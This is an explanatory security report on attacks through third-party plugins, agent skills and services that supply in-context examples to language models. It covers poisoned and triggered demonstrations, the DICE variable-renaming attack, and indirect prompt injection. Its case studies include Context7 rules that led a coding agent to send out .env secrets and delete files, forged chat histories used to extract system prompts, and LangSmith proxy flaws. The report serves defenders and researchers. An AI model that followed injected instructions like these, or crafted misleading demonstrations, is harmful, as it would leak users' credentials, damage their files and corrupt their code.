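# Security risks of third-party plugins, agents and services that supply in-context demonstrations

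## What demonstrations do and why people get them from others

A large language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters (the numerical weights that training produces). This ability is called in-context learning (ICL). Each worked example is a demonstration, usually an input paired with the desired output. Many users get demonstrations from others by installing a plugin, loading a package into an AI agent, copying a prompt from a public library or querying a hosted service. These examples go into the prompt alongside the user's own request. In this report, a supplier is any outside plugin, agent, library or service that writes, stores, selects or delivers demonstrations. Whoever controls a supplier's examples can influence the model's answers without needing access to the model.

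### Learning a task from the prompt

Suppose a programmer wants a model to label short pieces of Python code as defective or sound. The prompt starts with a one-line instruction, followed by three labeled snippets and a fourth without a label.

| Snippet | Label |
|---|---|
| `items[len(items)]` | defective |
| `items[len(items) - 1]` | sound |
| `names[len(names)]` | defective |
| `rows[len(rows) - 1]` | ? |

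Python counts positions from zero, so the first and third snippets index one position past the end of a list, while the second fetches the last entry of any non-empty list. The prompt doesn't include that rule. The model writes "sound" because the three finished rows make that the likely continuation.

*What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for building a prompt from demonstrations. With N examples, the demonstration block is D = x₁ ‖ y₁ ‖ … ‖ x_N ‖ y_N, where x is an input, y is its output and ‖ joins text end to end. The full prompt is D ‖ x_test, where x_test is the query. The model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer y is the product, over its tokens, of p(y_t | D, x_test, y_<t), the chance of each token given the demonstrations,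 the query and the tokens already written. D appears in every factor, so one altered label can shift any part of the answer.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compares prompting with demonstrations to its alternatives. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction. One-shot prompting adds a single demonstration, and few-shot prompting adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, whose prompt could hold 2,048 tokens. In fine-tuning, developers change the model's weights by training it further on thousands of labelled examples, often many more. The fine-tuned model then stays fixed, so its owner can test it once and store it, whereas a supplier of demonstrations can send different ones with every request.

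A model's zero-shot baseline is its score on a task when it is given no demonstrations. To be worth any risk, demonstrations from a third party must raise that score or give the user a benefit the score doesn't measure.

### Why the choice of examples matters

Examples convey requirements that nobody has stated. In Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, a prompt asks for a phone's specifications in JSON, a standard data format, and the model returns capitalised field names. When the prompt includes one example with lower-case field names, the model returns lower-case names, though the instruction never mentions case. The guide warns that models can also pick up patterns the writer did not intend.

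The choice of examples also affects accuracy. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model's accuracy at judging film reviews ranged from 86.9 to 95.8 percent across five random sets of examples. On factual questions, it answered 46 percent correctly when given the ten stored examples most similar to the query, and 31 percent when given the ten least similar. GPT-3 is an old model, and larger models tend to be steadier, but the effect persists. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reordering a fixed set of examples changed accuracy almost as much as replacing the set. On GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, order mattered slightly more. A supplier who only arranges the examples can therefore still affect accuracy.

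*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that for strong models, worked examples of reasoning mostly serve to align the format of the output and usually do not improve accuracy over the zero-shot baseline. Someone who wants help with arithmetic may therefore have no reason to get examples from a supplier. The finding does not cover tasks where the user needs a house format, or code for a software library that changed after the model's training. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, written for its 2026 models, still ranks examples among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. Examples that help little could also still do a lot of harm. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* notes that its Claude 4 generation and similar models attend very closely to the details of examples, which would include any wrong details.

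### How similarity retrieval picks them

A user can put the same examples in every prompt or pick new ones for each query. Gao and colleagues found that picking new ones for each query generally works better. When the task was writing comments for Java code, replacing a fixed, randomly chosen set with examples picked for each query raised a standard score of overlap with human-written comments from 17.3 to 37.0 on one dataset and from 19.6 to 22.4 on another.

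The usual method is similarity retrieval. An encoder, itself a trained model, turns the input half of each stored example into an embedding: a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a query arrives, the encoder embeds that as well. The software compares the query with each stored example, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

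The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For example, if a query is embedded as (3, 4) in a toy two-dimensional space, a stored example at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (4, −3) scores 0. The software inserts the k highest-scoring examples, with their stored answers, into the prompt ahead of the query.

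*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the metric for this kind of selection uses only the inputs, so an example's answer doesn't affect its ranking. In the toy case, the example at (4, 3) is selected whether its label is right or wrong. Someone who wants a bad example to reach the model only has to make its input resemble the queries they expect.

### Who supplies the examples

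Retrieval also explains much of the demand for outside help, since it needs a collection of labelled examples before the first query arrives. A small team that wants to screen code for defects may have none, and may lack the expertise to label one. Several kinds of supplier fill the gap:

- A prompt-construction plugin takes the user's query, chooses or writes demonstrations for it and assembles the finished prompt.
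- An agent package equips an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by calling tools; one common format is the agent skill, an installable folder of instructions, examples and sometimes scripts.
- A public prompt library offers ready-made prompts, often with examples inside, as in the LangSmith hub, whose operator does not review what users post, according to LangChain's *Manage prompts*.
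- A documentation server looks up current manuals and code samples and places them in the prompt.
- A hosted example store keeps demonstrations in the cloud and returns those closest to a query, as Google Cloud's *Example Store overview* describes.

Documentation servers often connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving AI applications tools, prompts and data from outside servers. Anthropic's plugin listing for one such server, *Context7*, shows 417,801 installs. People install the server because its code samples show the model how to use a library correctly, even though the samples may lack the paired form of the labelled snippets above.

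### How a supply goes bad

A poisoned demonstration is one that somebody has altered to make the model's later output wrong or harmful. One example would be the first row of the table above with its label changed to "sound". Such a demonstration can reach a user in three ways.

The supplier may be malicious and build the plugin or service to deliver bad examples. Such a supplier has a strong incentive to make the rest of the product good, because the attack works only if people use it. *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies this case.

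An intruder can also compromise an honest supplier. With a maintainer's password or write access to the stored examples, the intruder can replace them while the supplier's name and reputation stay the same. Even users who checked the supplier carefully before the intrusion will then receive the intruder's examples.

An honest supplier with sound security can also pass on what a malicious contributor wrote. A prompt library that accepts public submissions runs this risk by design, and so does a documentation server such as Context7. Context7 pulls its material directly from the source repositories of software projects, so anyone who can edit a project's documentation can affect what reaches the prompt. The contributor doesn't have to break into anything, and the supplier's logs would show normal operation.

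Investigating a supplier's character helps mainly when the supplier itself might be malicious. It reveals little about whether someone has stolen the supplier's password, and even less about demonstrations that strangers submitted and the supplier never read.

Demonstrations can also be wrong by accident. An annotator may mislabel a snippet, or a code sample may stop working when a library changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes such flaws because no adversary causes them. Faulty code affects the user who ships it in the same way whether it came from a mistake or an attack. Intent matters to an investigator, though, because accidental errors are untargeted, whereas an attacker can choose which inputs go wrong and try to hide them.

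Even a correct demonstration can make a model less accurate. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a demonstration's correctness from its utility. A demonstration is correct if its output is the one the task assigns to its input. Its utility is the model's expected error rate without it minus the expected error rate with it, so a harmful demonstration has negative utility. The paper's film-review case uses sentences such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative. The proposed explanation is that, when a prompt contains enough of these, the model starts to treat reversing sentiment as part of the rule and applies it to ordinary reviews. For some models, accuracy fell below the zero-shot baseline. Checking that every label is right is therefore not enough to show that a set of demonstrations is safe to use.

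### False examples and injected instructions

A false demonstration presents defective code as sound and leaves the model to generalise from it. An injected instruction is a sentence in the supplied text that tells the model to do something, such as approve all code or send a file to some address. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives inside third-party content rather than from the user. Vassilev and colleagues list it separately from backdoor poisoning and from supply chain attacks, but one bad delivery from a supplier can involve all of these.

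Injected commands and altered demonstrations call for different checks. A reader can often spot a command, and a filter can look for language addressed to the model. The altered row in the table contains no such language. It has the same form as its neighbours, and only someone who knows Python's indexing can tell that it is wrong. Telling the model to ignore commands in supplied material does not stop it from copying the error either, because the user wants it to imitate the examples.

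Demonstrations and instructions can arrive through the same channel because the model receives both as text. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, the task description and the demonstrations were parts of a single prompt, and this basic arrangement is still used. Anthropic advises developers to wrap examples in tags "so Claude can distinguish them from instructions". The tags help, but they are also text, and anyone who can write between them can write a command there. Some formats deliberately mix examples and instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification* recommends that a skill's main file contain step-by-step instructions along with examples of inputs and outputs. An agent that activates the skill loads the whole file, so a user who installs a skill for its examples also accepts its instructions.

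### Triggers, backdoors and attack success rate

A supplier whose examples were always wrong would soon lose its users. An attacker can avoid this by using a backdoor, an attack that causes harm only when a trigger appears and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour intact. The trigger can be a word, name or pattern. In the code-screening case, it might be a particular function name. The term "backdoor" is familiar from attacks on training data, which put the backdoor in the model's weights. With supplied demonstrations, the backdoor can sit entirely in the examples, or in the software that selects them, while the model itself remains unchanged.

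Casual testing can easily miss a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one query in a thousand, a test of 200 randomly chosen queries has about an 82 percent chance of not including it.

Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack gets its intended result. Studies differ over what counts as an attempt and what counts as success. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 snippets correctly with clean examples, and poisoned examples make 40 of those 80 answers wrong while the other 20 stay wrong. The ASR is 50 percent if only the 80 originally correct answers count as attempts, 40 percent if all 100 snippets count, and 60 percent if all 100 count and every wrong answer is a success.

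## Tracing who can change the examples before they reach the model

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works when the attacker can already change the demonstrations. In practice, that access depends on how the demonstrations are supplied, which usually involves more people than the name on the product suggests. A programmer who installs a plugin deals with one company, but the examples may come from that company's staff, its customers, strangers with free accounts or another language model. The user needs to know who supplies the examples and what each supplier can change before judging how much harm bad examples could do.

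### A map in five stages

Nearly every supply takes an example through the same five stages, though one person or program may handle several of them:

1. Writing: a person composes the example, or a program generates it.
2. Review: someone decides whether to accept it.
3. Storage: the example sits in a file, database or registry until software needs it.
4. Selection: software picks examples to go with a particular query.
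5. Delivery: software puts the chosen examples into the prompt and sends the prompt to the model.

At each stage, the user asks who has write access, who checks changes, and whether the user would see one. Write access here includes being able to change the ranking code at the selection stage and the address the prompt is sent to at the delivery stage.

In a code-screening prompt, the snippet `items[len(items)]` should have the label "defective". A contributor can mislabel it when submitting it. An intruder with the database password can change the label after a reviewer has approved it. Someone who controls selection can leave every label alone and choose the set of examples that misleads the model most. A program between the database and the model can rewrite the label in transit, so the stored copy still looks right. A check can only catch changes made before it, so the user should note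 where the last check happens and who can still change the examples after it.

The map is easiest to draw backwards from the model. The user captures one complete request on its way to the model and picks a demonstration in it. The user then finds the program that inserted the demonstration, the store that program read it from, the accounts that can edit the store, and finally the demonstration's author. If the supplier will not answer, the user marks that step "unknown" and plans as if an outsider could write there.

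A small experiment can show whether the user would see a change to the examples. Someone with write access changes one harmless word in a stored example. If the new word appears in the next prompt and nobody is notified, a malicious edit would also reach the model without notice. A user without write access can save the delivered examples at intervals and compare the copies.

### Google's Example Store on the map

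In Example Store, Google Cloud's hosted service for demonstrations, Google supplies the database and the search, but the customer usually writes the examples. A customer worried about poisoned demonstrations should therefore investigate its own staff, contractors, accounts and software before looking at Google.

Google Cloud's *Upload examples* recommends building examples from a model's output. If the model answered well, the developer saves the exchange unchanged, and if it answered badly, the developer saves a corrected version. Google Cloud also suggests adding examples after "adversarial or unexpected user queries". In such an example, a stranger may have written the query and a model may have drafted the response. If the developer saves the exchange without reading it closely, a stranger can contribute to the example store without having an account on it.

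The upload instructions contain no approval step, and an example becomes available immediately after upload, so review is left to the customer. A reviewer has to read every step of an example to catch errors like one in Google's own documentation. In a stored example shown in the sample output of Google Cloud's *Retrieve examples*, a user asks about the weather in Boston, but the model's tool call requests the weather in New York. The tool returns data for Boston anyway, and the model reports it. Because the question and the final answer match, only someone who reads the tool call will notice the wrong city. An agent that copied the example could look up the wrong place.

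Permissions determine who can change stored examples. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, the ordinary user role, `roles/aiplatform.user`, includes permission to write examples and to create, update and delete whole stores. Because predefined roles apply across a project, an administrator who gives a colleague this role to query a model also lets them edit the examples behind every agent in the project. Google recommends custom roles with only the permissions a person needs. Reading and writing examples are separate permissions, so a customer can give an agent read-only access to the store.

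According to Google Cloud's reference page, an upload leaves an existing example unchanged unless the uploader turns on the request's overwrite setting. This prevents accidental overwrites, but an intruder with write access can also turn the setting on.

To select examples, the service compares the query with each example's search key and returns the three closest examples by default. The uploader supplies the search key. Google's Python sample copies the user's question into that field, but the key is separate from the example's content, so the uploader can influence which queries retrieve the example. One upload request can carry five examples. If their keys match a certain kind of query better than the existing keys do, a single request can supply all three of the returned examples.

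How easily a customer can monitor the delivery of examples depends on the application. An agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit and linked to the store automatically fetches examples and adds them to its requests. Developers of other applications write the code that searches the store and inserts the results, so they can easily log the results there. Each result includes the example's identifier and similarity score, so developers can use the log to see which examples came before a bad answer. Customers can also list everything in the store, up to 100 examples per page, and compare the list with a saved copy.

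The most important feature for security is that new examples take effect at once, without the customer changing any code or redeploying the application. Many teams test an application when they release a new version, but an upload to the store does not trigger those tests, so an agent that passed them all can behave differently once someone adds an example. If several agents share a store, one upload affects them all. Google also promotes the examples as a way to show agents which function to call and with what arguments, so an upload can influence actions as well as answers. Write access to the store amounts to control over the agents' behaviour, and a customer should grant it as carefully as permission to change the code.

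### Strangers' instructions in Context7

The people who write examples in Example Store normally work for the customer. Context7, a documentation server for coding assistants, takes material from people whom neither the user nor the operator knows. Its operator, Upstash, let a software library's maintainers add "Custom Rules", instructions that help AI assistants interpret the library's documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that researchers at Noma Labs found no filtering of these rules. Context7 sent them to coding agents exactly as submitted.

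An attacker needed a GitHub account to register a library, then only had to add harmful rules and wait for a developer's assistant to look the library up. In the researchers' test, the assistant searched the developer's machine for `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys. It sent their contents to a repository that the attacker would control, then deleted local files as a supposed cleanup. The researchers also warned that attackers can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores, so a developer who relied on them could still have chosen a malicious library.

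Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. On 23 February, Upstash deployed a fix that sanitises the rules and adds further safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The flaw entered the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) six months later. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (NVD, 2026), published on 18 August, covers Context7 through version 2.1.2 and lists no fixed version. A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue that most security tools use. Upstash had already repaired the platform that serves the rules, so developers may learn little from their installed version about whether the rules it receives are clean. Anyone still on 2.1.2 or earlier should upgrade and ask Upstash whether the February fix covers their installation.

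Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. The score is based on an attacker with only low-level privileges, no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems connected to it. Upstash's servers could have run normally while its users lost files, so users have reason not to rely on a supplier's own monitoring.

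The flaw let instructions travel alongside genuine documentation. Sanitising the rules deals with that route, but each library's maintainers still supply the code samples in the documentation, and a filter for commands would not catch an incorrect sample. Outside contributions have raised similar problems both in an experiment with Context Hub, another documentation service, and in public registries that contained malicious skills.

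### Conversation history in the visitor's browser

A chat history has the same form as a set of demonstrations, with alternating user messages and replies. Developers sometimes supply demonstrations as made-up earlier turns of a conversation. Anyone who can rewrite the history can therefore insert examples as well as commands.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. They found these plugins on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024 and 17,474 in one from April 2025. Eight of the plugins, which about 8,000 sites used, keep the conversation history in the visitor's browser and send it back to the server with each new message. None of the eight checked whether the visitor had altered it, so visitors could change the chatbot's earlier replies. With seven of the eight, they could also add system messages, which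 models treat as instructions from the developer. An outsider therefore controls the storage stage on the map for these plugins.

The researchers tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. They asked each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A plain request worked on 1 percent of the sites. A forged system message raised that to 56 percent, and a forged assistant message raised it to 55 percent. The plugins' dashboards showed site owners no sign of the forged messages.

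These forged messages contained instructions. The researchers did not measure how well false question-and-answer pairs would mislead the chatbots, so the percentages do not apply to poisoned demonstrations. In this part of the study, the attacker is a visitor who tampers with their own conversation, and the forged history does not by itself reach anyone else.

Product reviews can enter a shop chatbot's context. Fifteen of the 17 plugins have tools that copy text from the owner's website into that context, and these tools do not separate the owner's text from text that customers posted. Of 100 randomly chosen online shops with working chatbots, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. Kaya and colleagues questioned the chatbots of those 36, and 13 gave specific details from the reviews. Those 13 shops were letting customers add text to the chatbot's context, probably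 without meaning to. The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the result shows exposure, not an attack.

Seven of the plugins made the problem worse by inserting the copied text as a system message, which gave a stranger's review the same standing as the owner's instructions. In laboratory tests on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, attacks through copied text succeeded least often when the software labelled the text as tool output, a category that models are trained to give less authority.

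The study also shows why the user should try to capture a complete request. Seven of the plugins run on WordPress and use the site owner's account with the model provider, so the owner can read the full request in the provider's logs. The other ten are commercial services, most of which connect through their own accounts, and their dashboards did not show the full prompt. The researchers had to question the chatbots to find out how these services labelled the copied text. Before choosing a plugin, a buyer can ask whose account it uses and whether the buyer will be able to see complete requests.

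In October 2024 the researchers reported the unchecked history to the makers of all eight plugins. The maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server by December. The maker of the second replied that some workflows need to modify messages. It left the flaw in place but made the plugin log a warning when it detects forged messages. The other makers had either not replied or not fixed the problem when the study appeared. The researchers also told the two leading makers about the risk from customer reviews, and neither had acted on it.

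### Prompts that carry settings

LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building and testing model applications, lets users share prompts and agents on its unreviewed public hub. Two flaws in LangSmith arose because a shared item can contain settings for the software as well as text for the model.

Researchers at Noma Security named the first flaw AgentSmith. The Hacker News (2025) describes how the attack would have worked. The attacker creates an agent, sets it to send its requests through a proxy server they control, and publishes it on the hub. A user finds the agent, clicks "Try It" and enters a prompt. The attacker's server receives the prompt and any attachments, and can also capture the user's OpenAI API key, the credential that lets software use a paid account. If the user clones the agent into their company's workspace, the proxy setting goes with it and the leak continues.

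The harm in AgentSmith came from a proxy address in the agent's connection settings, so a reviewer could have read every example in the agent and found nothing wrong. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* adds that a malicious proxy could alter the model's responses. Since the proxy receives the whole prompt, it could presumably alter the demonstrations too, after they had passed every earlier check.

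Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024. LangChain fixed it on its own servers on 6 November, so users had no new version to install. LangChain also added a warning for people who clone an agent with a custom proxy, and a banner on the description pages of such agents. The flaw became public in June 2025. Its severity score was 8.8 out of 10, but neither Noma nor LangChain found evidence of active exploitation, according to Hackread. In Security Magazine, Thomas Richards of the security company Black Duck advised anyone who had used a malicious proxy to replace their keys and check their logs. He expects malicious uploads to remain possible until such repositories vet what people submit.

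The second flaw affected programs that download prompts automatically. LangSmith's software development kit (SDK), a code library, can fetch a prompt from the hub by name. The prompt arrives as a manifest, a structured file from which the SDK builds software objects. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, a hostile manifest could send the application's model traffic to an attacker's server, or add system messages and prompt templates that change the application's behaviour. If the programmer had turned on an option called `secrets_from_env`, the manifest could also read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. Older versions of the SDK treated a stranger's prompt the same way as one from the user's own organisation.

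An application was exposed if it used a public prompt that an untrusted or compromised account had published or modified, without checking the prompt's contents. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) dates the advisory to 13 May. MITRE's *LangSmith Client SDK* (2026), the official catalogue record, followed on 27 May with a severity score of 7.1. The flaw affects the Python SDK before version 0.8.0 and the JavaScript and TypeScript SDK before 0.6.0. OSV also lists the `langchain` Python package before version 0.3.30, so updating the SDK alone may not be enough. The OSV entry has no information on whether anyone exploited the flaw.

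The patched SDK blocks public prompts by default. To fetch one, the programmer must set `dangerously_pull_public_prompt`. OSV advises doing so only after reviewing the prompt's contents, because trusting the publisher is not enough. The option does not check whether the prompt has changed since that review, so the programmer also needs to pin the reviewed version.

This protection does not cover prompts from the user's own organisation. Someone with a leaked API key or a colleague's stolen account can upload a malicious prompt, and the SDK will load it without any additional warning. Miggo Security found a separate LangSmith flaw, CVE-2026-25750, that could have let an attacker take over a logged-in user's account if the user opened a malicious site or link. LangChain fixed the hosted service two weeks after Miggo's report and released a patch for self-hosted installations five days later.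 A team that uses only its own prompts therefore depends, much like an Example Store customer, on how well it protects write access. OSV recommends that organisations treat prompts as executable configuration and review them as they would application code.

A hostile manifest could carry both connection settings and instructions. Prompt templates can also contain demonstrations, so an attacker could have delivered false examples the same way, although OSV does not list false examples separately.

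### No falsified demonstrations in these cases

None of these cases involved a supplier caught serving falsified demonstrations. In the attacks on Context7, the chatbots and LangSmith, outsiders abused a legitimate product through instructions or connection settings. Researchers showed that most of these attacks worked before anyone was known to have used them for harm.

That is only weak evidence that false examples are rare. A command to delete files, or an address that diverts a company's traffic, is recognisably a security flaw, and vulnerability databases record such flaws. A mislabelled snippet produces a wrong answer, but models also give wrong answers when nobody has tampered with the examples. A user who keeps no copy of the examples sent with each request has little chance of working out afterwards whether they caused the error. Evidence of what a malicious supplier could achieve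 with false examples alone has to come from experiments in which researchers played the supplier, such as the one by Ge and colleagues.

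## Judging what a malicious supplier could do: the DICE study of code tasks

Ge and colleagues took the role of a dishonest supplier in a 2024 study and named their attack DICE. The supplier is a plugin developer or hosted service that picks demonstrations for a programmer's query. It sends good demonstrations until a trigger appears, then sends altered ones meant to make the model get that one query wrong. It never changes the query.

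With five altered examples, a 2023 model's accuracy at spotting defective code fell from 60.31 to 14.55 percent, far worse than guessing. The damage to commercial models was much smaller, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a current one.

### Correct examples that mislead

DICE first retrieves stored examples whose code resembles the user's, as an honest supplier would. Gao and colleagues treat the selection, order and number of examples as the main choices in building a prompt with demonstrations, and a malicious supplier controls all three. The harm comes from the second stage, when DICE renames local variables in the chosen examples.

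Renaming a program's variables doesn't change how it runs. In the code-screening prompt, changing `items[len(items)]` to `rows[len(rows)]` still leaves code that reads past the end of the list, so "defective" is still the right label. DICE's demonstrations therefore stay correct, and a reviewer who only checks labels will approve them all. But renaming does change their utility, which is the difference they make to the model's error rate.

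The software finds harmful variable names by trial and error. It estimates which variables the model's prediction depends on most, tries plausible substitute names, and reruns the user's query with each changed example. It keeps a change that flips the answer. If no name flips it, the software keeps the one that came closest and moves to the next variable. In a yes-or-no task, a flip means the model gives the opposite answer. For written output, Ge and colleagues count a flip when the average quality score falls by more than half.

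The search uses the model's embeddings to choose substitutes, so it works directly only on models whose internals the supplier can access. With five examples, it also needed an average of 114 queries for each successful flip of a defect judgement on StarChat and 252 on CodeLlama, the two open models in the study. Ge and colleagues estimate that the search takes minutes to hours for each model instance. A plugin that normally answers in a second would therefore stall whenever the trigger appeared, unless the supplier had prepared altered examples in advance for queries it could predict.

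The study does not test the trigger in any of its four research questions, and it describes the trigger inconsistently. In one passage the plugin looks for the trigger in the user's code, and in another it looks in the demonstrations. Either version is easy to build, since a plugin is ordinary software and can check for a name before it picks examples, but the two require different tests. If the trigger is in the user's code, a supplier can target one company's project, so the test queries have to contain that project's real names. If it is in the demonstrations, the tester has to vary which stored examples a query retrieves.

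The published accuracy figures are for a supplier that attacks every query. If one query in a thousand contained the trigger, a 45.76-point drop in accuracy on those queries would lower average accuracy by less than 0.05 points.

### Defect and clone detection

Ge and colleagues attacked StarChat-β (16 billion parameters) and CodeLlama-7b-Instruct (7 billion). In defect detection, the model judges whether a C function from the FFmpeg or QEMU projects is vulnerable. In clone detection, it judges whether two Java methods do the same job. The table gives accuracy in percent.

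| Task | Model | No examples | Five clean examples | Five altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeLlama | 49.80 | 64.32 | 25.81 |
| Defect detection | StarChat | 49.46 | 60.31 | 14.55 |
| Clone detection | CodeLlama | 53.49 | 79.05 | 29.08 |
| Clone detection | StarChat | 4.85 | 83.94 | 19.08 |

Clean examples raised StarChat's defect detection accuracy 10.85 points above its zero-shot baseline. Altering those examples lowered it by 45.76 points, so about three quarters of the loss was a drop below the baseline and the rest was lost benefit. With the altered examples, StarChat chose the wrong one of two possible labels about 85 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong only about half the time, so the altered examples were steering the model towards wrong answers.

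For a user who screens code, missing a defect is usually worse than a false alarm. Ge and colleagues don't separate the two, but their figures contain the answer. They report accuracy, a, and the F1 score, F, which combines the share of flagged functions that are defective with the share of defective functions that the model flags. The share of all functions that the model correctly flags as defective is then

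T = F(1 − a) / (2(1 − F))

For StarChat, T fell from 25.2 percent with clean examples to 11.5 percent with altered ones, so the model missed more than half of the defects it had been catching. Correctly cleared functions fell further, from 35.1 to 3.1 percent of the total, so false alarms on sound code accounted for about 70 percent of the lost accuracy. For a supplier that wants to get one vulnerable function past the screen, the attack is less effective than the headline figure suggests, though still a serious threat.

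The same formula shows that the zero-shot baseline was poor. Without examples, T is 49.5 percent, which is StarChat's entire accuracy. The model recognized almost no sound functions as sound and most likely labeled every function defective, so its users had good reason to want examples.

The baseline accuracy of 4.85 percent for clone detection is probably a misprint. The table lists it beside an F1 score of 65.53, which would require an accuracy of at least 48.7 percent.

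A larger problem is that the reported attack success rates (ASRs) conflict with the accuracy figures, which are the better guide. Ge and colleagues give an ASR of 50.02 percent for StarChat's defect detection with five examples, but the model lost 45.76 of its 60.31 points of accuracy, so at least 76 percent of its correct answers became wrong. The figures are still inconsistent if the ASR is a share of all functions. It then can't be lower than the fall in accuracy, because at least that share of functions must have changed from right to wrong. Yet it is lower in seven of the table's twelve rows, including StarChat's clone detection, where accuracy fell by 64.86 points and the stated ASR is 40.78 percent.

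Harm grew with the number of examples. StarChat's accuracy in defect detection fell to 35.07 percent with one altered example, 20.61 with three and 14.55 with five. Ge and colleagues conclude that extra demonstrations amplify the attack. But the extra demonstrations also gave the search more variables to try, and the average number of queries per flip rose from 1.31 to 113.90, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more demonstrations from that of a larger search. Users still have reason to ask whether more examples are worth having. With one clean example, StarChat scored 59.64 percent on defect detection, and four more added less than a point. In clone detection, though, going from one to five raised accuracy from 71.75 to 83.94 percent.

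The study also concludes that DICE is especially effective against better models. It bases this on a comparison of two models, of which CodeLlama was better at defect detection when given three or five clean examples.

### Summaries and translations

When the models wrote one-sentence descriptions of code, the attack mostly cancelled the benefit of having examples. Ge and colleagues scored the descriptions with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, all of which measure overlap with a human-written reference. The table shows the mean of the three scores.

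| Language and model | No examples | Five clean examples | Five altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, CodeLlama | 12.9 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Java, StarChat | 11.5 | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Python, CodeLlama | 14.0 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| Python, StarChat | 12.4 | 18.3 | 13.1 |

The study reports these losses as 26 to 40 percent of the score with clean examples. Scores with the altered examples were close to the zero-shot baseline, so a user was about as well off as one who had never installed the plugin. The study also tried one, three and seven examples. Across the sixteen combinations of model, language and number of examples, the mean score with altered examples was above the baseline in half and below it in the other half. The largest shortfall was 2.4 points.

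Overlap scores are a crude measure of harm. A description can share most of its words with the reference and still misstate what the code does, and a low score may only reflect different wording. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a supplier could make a model describe dangerous code as safe.

The results were different for translation from Java to C#. Without examples the models hardly managed the task, with BLEU scores of 0.74 for CodeLlama and 1.22 for StarChat. Seven clean examples raised these to 58.63 and 59.02. Altering the examples cut CodeLlama's score to 18.20 but left StarChat's at 53.93. On this measure, StarChat's users would have kept nearly all the benefit of the examples despite the attack. BLEU doesn't test whether the translated code runs, so a few changed characters could break a program without much effect on the score. StarChat's loss was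 also smaller with seven examples than with one, contrary to the study's claim that more examples mean more harm.

Some entries in these tables look like copying errors. StarChat's ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore values after the attack are identical for Java with three examples and Python with one. In the translation table, CodeLlama with three examples and StarChat with one have the same METEOR and BERTScore values. CodeLlama's METEOR score with three examples is more than twice its scores with five and seven, so the attack probably lowered it more than the table shows. The five-example results above don't depend on these entries.

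### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo

A supplier usually can't run the search on a commercial model, so Ge and colleagues built a version of the attack that transfers between models. They looked for a single set of altered examples that worked across a random group of queries on CodeLlama, then gave that set to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4-turbo. This also removes the delay, because the supplier can do the search beforehand.

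The effect was much weaker. With three altered examples, the average score for Java descriptions fell by 12.98 percent on GPT-3.5 and 24.18 percent on GPT-4-turbo. For Python, the falls were 3.51 and 4.60 percent. The study's text attributes the 24.18 percent fall, the largest for a commercial model, to Python, but the table lists it under Java, and recalculating from the Java scores gives the same figure.

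Ge and colleagues report no zero-shot score for either commercial model, so it is unclear whether the altered examples made the models perform worse than they would with no examples, or only removed the benefit of clean ones. GPT-4-turbo's mean score on Java was 13.5 with three altered examples, still higher than the 8.6 it got with one clean example. These models were also tested only on code descriptions, so the study's alarming finding, the reversal of defect judgements, was not tested on a commercial model.

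### Human readers and automatic filters

Six people with coding experience rated demonstrations altered by DICE and two earlier attacks, MHM and CodeAttack, without knowing which method had produced each. They judged how natural the code looked, how similar it was to the query and how well it fitted its label. DICE scored highest on all three. MHM also renames variables but gives them odd names, and CodeAttack can produce code that doesn't compile.

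The reader test shows that DICE is harder to notice than two clumsy alternatives. It doesn't establish what Ge and colleagues infer, that people can't tell DICE's examples from authentic code, because the readers compared only the three attacks and had no unaltered examples to rate.

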